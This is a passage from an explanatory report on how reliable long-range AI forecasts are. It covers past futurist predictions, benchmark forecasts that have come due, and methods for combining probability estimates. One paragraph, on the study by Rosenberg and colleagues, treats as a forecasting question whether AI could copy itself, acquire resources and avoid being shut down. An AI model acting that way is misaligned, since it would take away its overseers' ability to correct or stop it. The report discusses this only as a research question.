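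More data may not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people who expect an acceleration and people who expect a plateau hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so both can explain the same observations. For example, Christiano's side can interpret the doubling that METR found at Anthropic as the beginning of a feedback loop, while someone who expects bottlenecks can interpret it as a single gain from automating the easiest work. Only further measurements of the pace would distinguish these interpretations, and if the fast scenario is right, there may be little time left to act on them.

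## How past long-range forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check the dates that surveys, models and scenarios give for transformative AI, but older forecasts whose dates have passed offer some idea of how far to trust such forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His employer, Open Philanthropy, makes forecasts of this kind about its own grants. He learned very little from the record.

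### Why the old record teaches so little

Many old forecasts are too vague to mark as right or wrong. In 1964, someone predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what counted as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check. A forecaster in 1980 expected 400 cities to have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years, and it isn't clear what counts as a city.

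Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% confident in each, but a terrible one if they were 90% confident. Words such as "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities.

Even a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone can correctly predict that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To detect skill, we need to know how a simple method, such as extending the previous trend, would have done on the same questions, and Muehlhauser rarely found such a comparison. He also found no sign that the organisers of the best-known exercises had ever gone back to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. When one method did beat another, researchers had usually not assigned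 people to methods at random, so the people using the better-performing method may simply have been better forecasters.

Muehlhauser's last reason is that even a good study may concern the wrong kind of question. Philip Tetlock's experts forecast things like whether a party would keep its majority two elections later, which they could base on many earlier elections. Open Philanthropy often has to forecast events with no such history, such as transformative AI. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it had so many problems that he advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

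### Science-fiction writers and futurists

For a simpler test, Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, asked the research firm Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched 475 files of their nonfiction. The table shows the share of predictions for at least 30 years ahead that came true, leaving out those that Arb considered ambiguous. The last column comes from subtracting the predictions about technology itself from the total.

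| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 |

In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also thought ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls the three writers' collective record mediocre but not hopeless. He points out that they were mostly guessing, whereas people who forecast transformative AI today have spent thousands of hours on the question. He thinks today's forecasts would justify taking the possibility seriously even if they were no better than Asimov's.

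The totals are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of these predictions an ordinary well-informed person would have got right. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Some of the grades are also debatable. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, a reader called simon objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. The first person orbited the Earth 12 years after Heinlein wrote this. On the other hand, counting the ambiguous predictions as failures would lower the success rates to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein.

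The difference between the last two columns is more useful than the totals because the writers and graders are the same in both. All three writers predicted technological capabilities better than social effects, although the samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post based on wide reading, similarly suggests that futurists have judged feasibility fairly well but have often expected things too soon and shown little ability to foresee social consequences. If this also holds for AI, forecasts of AGI deserve more trust than forecasts of the transformation that might follow, and predicted dates deserve limited trust.

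Professional futurists have not clearly done better. Of the many predictions Ray Kurzweil made in 1999, about half of those for 2009 came true or nearly so, but among those for 2019, failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one. He relied heavily on exponential trends. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, but nothing close to that has happened. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a famous futurist work from the 1960s, did better than Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with about 45% of its forecasts judged accurate.

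That 45% would be respectable if Kahn and Wiener had meant their forecasts as roughly even bets. Muehlhauser thinks they meant about 90% to 95%, which would make them badly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident people can still have interesting ideas that are reasonably likely to be right. This is a fair defence of futurists as a source of possibilities, but anyone using a published probability of transformative AI needs that probability to be well calibrated.

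### Political forecasts after 25 years

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance over about five years. Muehlhauser noticed that this fall, which people often cite as proof that longer forecasts are worthless, was smaller than he had assumed. He also noticed that none of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts had reached their end dates when the book appeared in 2005. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy review, he adds that superforecasters in a later tournament were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before.

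In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 people had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and 40 more about whether borders would change or regions would break away. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were highly educated people from other fields.

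The researchers used the quadratic penalty common in forecasting tournaments. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicted no change. The other gave every case the same probability of change, equal to the share of cases in which change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

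| Average penalty | Nuclear weapons, 5 years | Nuclear weapons, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| True frequency for every case | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were still clearly more accurate than other forecasters' after 25 years. Specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

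Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Over 25 years, they assigned a 37% probability to the border changes that happened, while non-specialists assigned 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helps more with nuclear weapons because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind border changes.

This is evidence that some forecasts can be useful after 25 years, but there isn't much of it. The study had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that the questions were easy and the period was calm. The results in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* also suggest that the questions were easy. If we pick one case in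 which a country acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and one in which it did not, specialists would have given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time, and generalists 89% of the time.

The longest forecasts in the study concern nuclear war. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave it a 5% chance of happening within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. Over a hundred years, the two groups gave it 40% and 42%. The specialists have the better record so far, but this doesn't tell us which group to believe about the century, because their hundred-year forecasts are nearly the same. The specialists' lead is also fragile, because they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007.

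Tetlock and colleagues also found that people did not raise their estimates enough for longer periods. A steady 10% chance every five years adds up to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, over 25 years, but most forecasters who started at 10% or more ended up below the figure this formula gives. AI forecasters may make the same mistake, which would make their estimates for 2100 too low relative to their estimates for the next decade. But a lower figure could be reasonable if they expect the yearly chance to fall.

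Building AGI resembles building a nuclear weapon in that both take money, scarce equipment and skilled people, at least some of which outsiders can observe. But by 1997, physicists had known how to make nuclear weapons for half a century, whereas nobody has yet made AGI. Predicting how society would respond to AGI seems more like answering the border questions, on which specialists did no better than others.

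### Old predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made over about sixty years, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in this range is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the predictor may have retired before it passes. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed.

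In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong because of a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts also argued that collections of public statements contain too many early dates, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a prediction. The typical researcher of the time may therefore have expected a longer wait than the 95 public predictions suggest.

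The cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years is also weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. If AI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it would take more than 20 years would be 0.966^20, or 50%. A sensible forecaster would therefore put the median 20 years away in 1960, again in 1980 and again in 2000.

This defence is limited, because at 3.4% a year the chance of no human-level AI in sixty years is only about 12.5%. Sixty years without it should have led forecasters to lower the rate or explain what had changed. Anyone who gives a similar date today needs evidence that earlier forecasters lacked, such as the spread of working AI systems. The old predictions are still a good reason to distrust a date given without an argument.

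### Recent AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasts made in the past ten years are easier to check because many concern specific tasks or tests. Most of the incorrect ones predicted too little progress.

| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI writes a good high-school essay by 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 | Expected slower progress |
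| AI researchers, 2016 | A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022 | No robot could do this by then | Expected faster progress |
| AI researchers, 2022 | AI writes simple Python programs by about 2027 | Possible in 2023 or 2024 | Expected slower progress |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Achieved in July 2025 | Expected slower progress |
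| Tournament experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Achieved in July 2025 | Expected slower progress |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | Best score of 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Expected slower progress |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A detailed path for AI progress in 2025 | About two thirds of the predicted pace | Expected faster progress |

The researchers' forecasts come from the AI Impacts surveys, and 80,000 Hours made the Python comparison. The laundry example shows that researchers did not underestimate progress on every task. Physical tasks have often taken longer than people expected. For example, most of the dates for self-driving cars that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected proved too early.

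The Forecasting Research Institute has checked forecasts against outcomes for four AI questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One was about the mathematical olympiad, and the others were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

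The superforecasters were clearly too cautious, but their four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Language models improved quickly at many things at once, so a forecaster who underestimated this general progress would naturally miss all four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least expected one.

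A later forecast missed in a similar way, though the test was very small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey of its expert panel from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

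A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. The experts therefore probably underestimated progress, but five solved problems are too few to show that they were wrong by five years. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

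*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for that year, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly two thirds as fast as predicted. In the scenario, AI surpasses every human AI researcher in September 2027, 29 months after publication. At two thirds of the speed, this would take about 43 months, until late 2028. This estimate assumes that progress stays behind by the same proportion, although the scenario depends on progress speeding up. The project graded its own predictions, so an outside check would be useful.

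The errors differ in kind because the groups answered different questions. The superforecasters and experts gave probabilities for particular results, whereas *AI 2027* described one path in detail, which its authors did not all consider the most likely. Still, events between 2022 and 2025 fell between the cautious forecasts and the most aggressive well-known scenario, and averaging the two would probably have been more accurate than either.

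### What this means for forecasts of 2100

The recent errors are a good reason to expect AI to reach its next milestones earlier than cautious forecasters think, but a weaker reason to raise the probability for the whole century. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, then raises that to 4% after seeing how fast AI has improved. The chance that it arrives within four years almost doubles, from 8% to 15%. The chance that it arrives by 2100, counted from the end of 2026, grows proportionally much less, from 78% to 95%.

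The change is smaller still if part of the forecaster's doubt has nothing to do with speed. If the forecaster also gives a 20% chance that some lasting obstacle will prevent transformative AI altogether, the two probabilities for 2100 become 62% and 76%. Rapid progress on tests should lower the 20% somewhat, but how much depends on the obstacle. For example, a high programming score is good evidence that language models can reason, but almost no evidence about whether governments will ban advanced AI.

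Forecasting one to three years ahead may also take different skills from forecasting 75 years ahead. Following new models closely and extending recent trends helps with predicting next year's test scores, but forecasting 2100 requires judging whether those trends will last, what could replace them and how societies will react. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-range existential risk, so picking the most accurate people would not have settled the tournament's main disagreement.

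There are few other ways to test the long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even if AGI arrives, a single date will reveal little about whether a person who gave a probability was well calibrated. The results of Tetlock's nuclear specialists suggest that skill can last for 25 years on a suitable subject, but the evidence doesn't extend beyond that. When Tetlock and colleagues projected the growth of errors further, the specialists still did better at a hundred years than a forecaster who always answers 50%, while both groups of border forecasters did no better than that soon after fifty years. These projections are based on only three time spans, and always answering 50% is a very poor strategy for rare events.

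Benchmark errors are an even less direct guide to economic change. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to pass a test in 2035 and it passed in 2025. AI may have gained the relevant ability ten years early, which would be a reason to expect economic effects sooner too. Or the test may have required less ability than it seemed to, in which case the forecaster should trust the test less and keep the economic forecast unchanged. The second explanation is often at least partly right, because tests have clear questions and answers and developers can train their models for them. Sarma and colleagues also report that test questions often leak into the training data and that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum useful score within two years of release.

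Companies may also be slow to reorganise around new tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. The experts who underestimated AI's mathematics scores may therefore still be right that economic growth will rise only moderately, or it may rise even less than they expect. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all predicted technology more accurately than its effects, and no one has yet shown that this isn't also true of AI forecasters.

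Some of the panel's economic forecasts can be checked fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. If three such companies appear by 2027, experts will have underestimated an economic change, not just a test score, although a company's value can reflect investors' hopes as much as its output.

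## Comparing and combining the estimates

The main estimates of the chance of AGI, transformative AI or something similar by 2100 range from 20% to over 90%. In the table, ≈ marks a value derived from published figures, usually by assuming a constant hazard rate between the two nearest dates. A dagger (†) marks an estimate that newer forecasts have superseded.

| Kind of evidence | Made | Target | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
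|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2024 | AI can do every task (HLMI) | under 50% | over 50% | – |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2024 | AI can do every occupation (FAOL) | – | under 50% | ≈50% |
| Survey of AI researchers † | 2023 | HLMI | ≈31% | ≈52% | ≈77% |
| Survey of AI researchers † | 2023 | FAOL | ≈10% | ≈20% | ≈46% |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey † | 2012–13 | AI matches a typical human in most professions | under 50% | ≈50% | over 90% |
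| Tournament, superforecasters † | 2022 | Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists | ≈7% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Tournament, experts † | 2022 | The same | ≈18% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Samotsvety forecasters | 2023 | AI passes an adversarial Turing test | ≈43% | 63% | 81% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | ≈16% | ≈40% | 80% |
| Metaculus | 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotic one | over 50% | – | – |
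| Base rates (Davidson) | 2021 | AI does any cognitive task at human cost | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| Computing-power model (Cotra) † | 2020 | Somebody can afford to train transformative AI | ≈22% | ≈47% | 78% |
| Karnofsky's judgement | 2021 | Transformative AI | over 10% | ≈36% | ≈67% |
| Ten-step scenario (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 2023 | AI does nearly all valuable work, at scale | under 0.4% | ≈7% | 41% |

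The highest estimate for 2036 is more than a hundred times the lowest, but for 2100 it is less than five times the lowest.

### Why the numbers differ

The choice of target makes a large difference in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, where answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions differ by about 30 percentage points for both 2050 and 2100. Other answers are also hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours notes that the median researcher gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, but the HLMI forecast implies about a 44% chance that AI will be able to do every task by then.

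The 2022 and 2023 surveys best show how estimates vary with the date of the survey. AI Impacts asked mostly identical questions fourteen months apart, and the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades.

Forecasts sometimes move later. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI both moved two years later in the year to February 2026. Differences between groups also depend partly on when each group was asked. 80,000 Hours compares company leaders, who in January 2025 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2026, with superforecasters, who gave it the same chance by about 2047. Part of that 21-year gap exists because the superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT.

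No two published estimates differ only in whether they assume that science continues undisrupted, an assumption that applies only to the HLMI question. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that no war, pandemic or depression derails AGI by 2100 at 90% × 95% × 98%, or 84%. Multiplying the 77% for HLMI by this gives about 65%, so the assumption may raise the HLMI estimate by about 12 points.

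The 2022 tournament is the clearest evidence of real disagreement because superforecasters and experts answered the same question in the same months. Even after they read each other's arguments, their medians differed by 25 points for 2050 and 10 for 2100. Sarma and colleagues trace such disagreement to three questions: whether current methods are enough for AGI, how fast AGI would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would improve once it could do research. Language models drafted most of their review, so it is more useful as a guide to the positions than as a source of figures.

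### Whether current methods are enough

People who think current methods are enough point to scaling laws, which have held while training compute grew enormously. They expect larger models with better training and tools to reach AGI. LeCun objects that language models learn only from descriptions of the world, and other critics point out that models can fail on problems unlike those in their training data. Some argue that current systems could not invent the methods that would replace them, so people would have to invent them. High-quality training text may also run out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the public supply between 2026 and 2032, though AI-written text may make up for some of the shortage.

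*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that AI progress is broad. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Performance improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

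Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends persist. Extrapolating the odds of success gives a similar result. They rose from 1.5 to about 2.3 in five quarters, and at that rate they would reach about 15 by the end of 2030, a success rate of 94%. But success required only work of "minimally sufficient quality", and the researchers had selected tasks that language models could attempt. The study therefore can't show whether the same methods will work for everything else.

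Someone can believe that AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. In a small Cybernews poll reported by Playtech, 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI required a fundamental discovery, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. Yet 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to 118%, at least 19 people must have both thought a discovery was needed and given one of those two answers about timing.

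Whether current methods are enough to reach AGI matters much more for 2050 forecasts than for 2100 forecasts. In a hypothetical example, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 95% chance by 2100 if current methods are enough. If they are not, it has a 1.5% chance each year from the end of 2026, which gives 30% by 2050 and 67% by 2100. The gap between the two cases is 60 percentage points for 2050 but only 28 for 2100.

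### How fast capability spreads through the economy

People who expect AI to spread quickly argue that competition will force firms to adopt it. Those who expect slow change cite liability and public opposition, as well as the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Economic statistics cannot yet show which group is right, because a lack of measurable gains is consistent with either view while firms are still reorganising.

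People's own impressions are unreliable too. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI. The programmers' misjudgment is a better reason for caution, since many surveys ask workers how much AI helps them.

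In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study, to find out whether people disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do or about its economic effects. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff but only 5% of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

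In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar. This suggests that the two groups disagree more about AI's abilities than about how those abilities would affect jobs. But unemployment is only one economic effect, and employees of an AI company are an unusual group.

Economists and technologists can also accept rapid progress without predicting explosive growth. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports a survey of economists, tech workers and forecasters. In the fastest scenarios, US growth reached levels not seen since the Second World War, far below the 30% a year that Davidson calls explosive.

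A delay between AGI and transformation lowers forecasts for mid-century much more than those for 2100. If transformation always came twenty years after AGI, the expert panel's 40% for 2050 would fall to 7%, because AGI would have to arrive by 2030. Its 80% for 2100 would still be about 70%. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 25% chance that fewer than three years will pass between AGI and its use in half of knowledge work. He notes that the personal computer took about twenty years to spread through workplaces and that AI has so far spread faster.

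### How fast AI speeds up its own development

Forecasters call the rise from human-level AI to far more capable AI "takeoff", but they measure it differently. Bostrom measures how long the rise takes. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be transformative.

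In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI developers would make as much progress in two years as they had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This figure presumably comes from the superforecasters, since the specialists' estimate was already higher. If so, much of the superforecasters' scepticism was about whether AI would become that capable, rather than whether such AI would speed up progress.

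Alexander calls self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his model, because nobody knows how far a shortage of computing power would limit it. If self-improvement accelerated AI progress in the 2030s, forecasts for 2050 would rise considerably, but many people who doubt this will happen still expect progress at an ordinary pace to produce AGI before 2100.

### A study of concerned and sceptical forecasters

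In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions that would bring opposing sides closer. In April and May 2023, they paired 11 people concerned about AI with 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, not about when transformative AI would arrive.

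Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in video calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Together with the researchers, they suggested about 250 questions whose answers might change their minds, mostly about events before 2030. Participants spent around ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four.

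The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the political and public response to AI, not the sceptics' arguments.

The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For this question, the middle pair was a sceptic, Blake, who gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and a concerned participant, Yael, who gave it 22.9% (both names are pseudonyms). If METR found these abilities, Blake would barely change his estimate and Yael would raise hers to 30.5%, so their disagreement would grow. If METR did not, Yael would lower hers to 19.4%. The researchers weighted the two outcomes by their likelihood and calculated that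 the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

Other popular topics were even less useful. Learning how much AI had affected economic growth in the near term would close about 0.1% of the typical gap. Answering some questions would widen the gap. If well-known safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, concerned participants would lower theirs too, but most sceptics would not change their views.

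The study tested these questions one at a time, so several surprises together might have a larger effect. It is also not unusual for such projects to change few minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

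The participants' other forecasts are more relevant to transformative AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median sceptic gave only a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, while the median concerned participant gave 43%. The 30 years between the two deadlines explain little of this difference, since at a constant hazard rate the sceptics' 90% by 2100 would imply about 75% by 2070.

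The sceptics argued that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to use the technology. Their median chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 without wide deployment was 20%, compared with 4% among concerned participants. In Sacher and colleagues' results, by contrast, the two groups disagreed about capability but linked it to unemployment in much the same way. The 2023 study cannot show which pattern is more common, because it had so few participants and the researchers had picked them because they disagreed.

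### Rules for combining forecasts

Combining forecasts makes sense only if they describe the same event by the same date. Averaging one person's forecast of AGI with another's forecast of explosive growth does not give the probability of any particular event.

Suppose that five people answer the same question with 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 20%. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and takes their geometric mean by multiplying the five numbers together and taking the fifth root:

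(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5 × 9)^(1/5) = 0.28

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.28 / 1.28, or 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues used this method to combine Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% for the METR finding into 22.17%.

The mean makes sense when each forecast represents a different theory, one of which is right, and we have no reason to prefer any of them. The median is useful when some answers may be careless. The geometric mean of odds responds consistently to new evidence. If everyone learns something that triples their odds, the combined odds triple too. The mean lacks this property. Tripling the odds of the 35% average gives 62%, but tripling everyone's odds and then averaging the probabilities gives 48%.

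The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to extreme confidence. If the most sceptical person says 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean hardly changes and the median stays at 20%, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 22% to 10%. One answer of zero would make the result zero no matter what the other four people thought. This makes the method risky for surveys that people answer quickly, since few of them can tell 1% from 0.01%.

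If hazard rates represent rival theories, we should average the probabilities they imply rather than the rates themselves. Suppose we think the yearly chance of transformative AI is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. Over the 74 years to the end of 2100, the first rate implies a 98% chance and the second 7%, for a mean of about 52%. Averaging the rates instead gives 2.55% a year, which implies an 85% chance over the same period.

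The averaged rate is wrong because it stays constant, whereas each year without transformative AI is evidence for the lower rate. After 20 such years, the weight on 5% falls from 50% to 27%, and the chance for the next year falls from 2.55% to 1.4%. After 50 years, that chance is below 0.5%. Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty therefore makes the combined hazard rate decline, even if the rate is constant under each theory.

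The choice of forecasts can matter more than the formula used to combine them. The 2100 figures are 77% from the 2023 HLMI survey, 80% from the expert panel, 78% from Cotra's model, 20% from Davidson's base rates and 41% from the ten-step scenario. If we ignore the differences in their targets, the mean is 59%, the median is 77% and the geometric mean of odds gives 60%. Replacing the HLMI figure with the same survey's 46% for FAOL lowers these to 53%, 46% and 54%. There is also a case for leaving out Davidson's figure, which he meant only as a starting point.

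### How independent the estimates are

Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models as independent, and argue that the evidence for earlier dates is stronger because all three have shifted that way. But the forecasters read much of the same work, as did the teams in the 2022 tournament. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study prepared by reading Karnofsky's essays. Alexander and the AI Futures Project both base their dates partly on METR's time horizons. According to 80,000 Hours, Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, also worked on a forecast for *AI 2027*.

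Several of the estimates also have ties to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, Cotra and Davidson all worked there, and it funded the study by Rosenberg and colleagues and ran the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with treating investment as evidence, because the companies that spend the most on AI also make some of the boldest predictions about it.

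A forecast can be right even if it isn't independent of the others. If forecasters all became more confident after ChatGPT because it was good evidence, they were right to, but we should count that evidence only once. Suppose someone starts at Davidson's 17% and treats two forecasts as separate pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if AGI is coming this century as if it isn't. The odds rise ninefold and the probability becomes 65%. If the second forecaster merely copied the first, the odds should only triple, which gives 38%.

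Averaging dependent forecasts also removes less error than it seems to. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.6, the answer is about 1.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AGI, and nobody can until more of them resolve.

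One partial solution is to average similar forecasts first and then combine the group averages. In the set of five estimates that includes the HLMI figure, the survey, the panel and Cotra's model all give close to 78%. Treating them as one forecast lowers the overall mean from 59% to 46%. That probably gives them too little weight, since Cotra derived her requirements from biology and not from other people's opinions, but counting all three in full gives them too much. Davidson's base rates overlap least with the other estimates, because they leave out recent AI progress.

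## Very small probabilities and decisions that rest on them

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the lowest of the main estimates, a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that when a calculated probability is very low, the chance of a mistake in the argument behind it can matter more than the result.

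### When the argument may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The reader's overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

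Far more than one in a billion arguments are flawed. Journals retract about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers, and one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since a paper can be wrong without anyone retracting it. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

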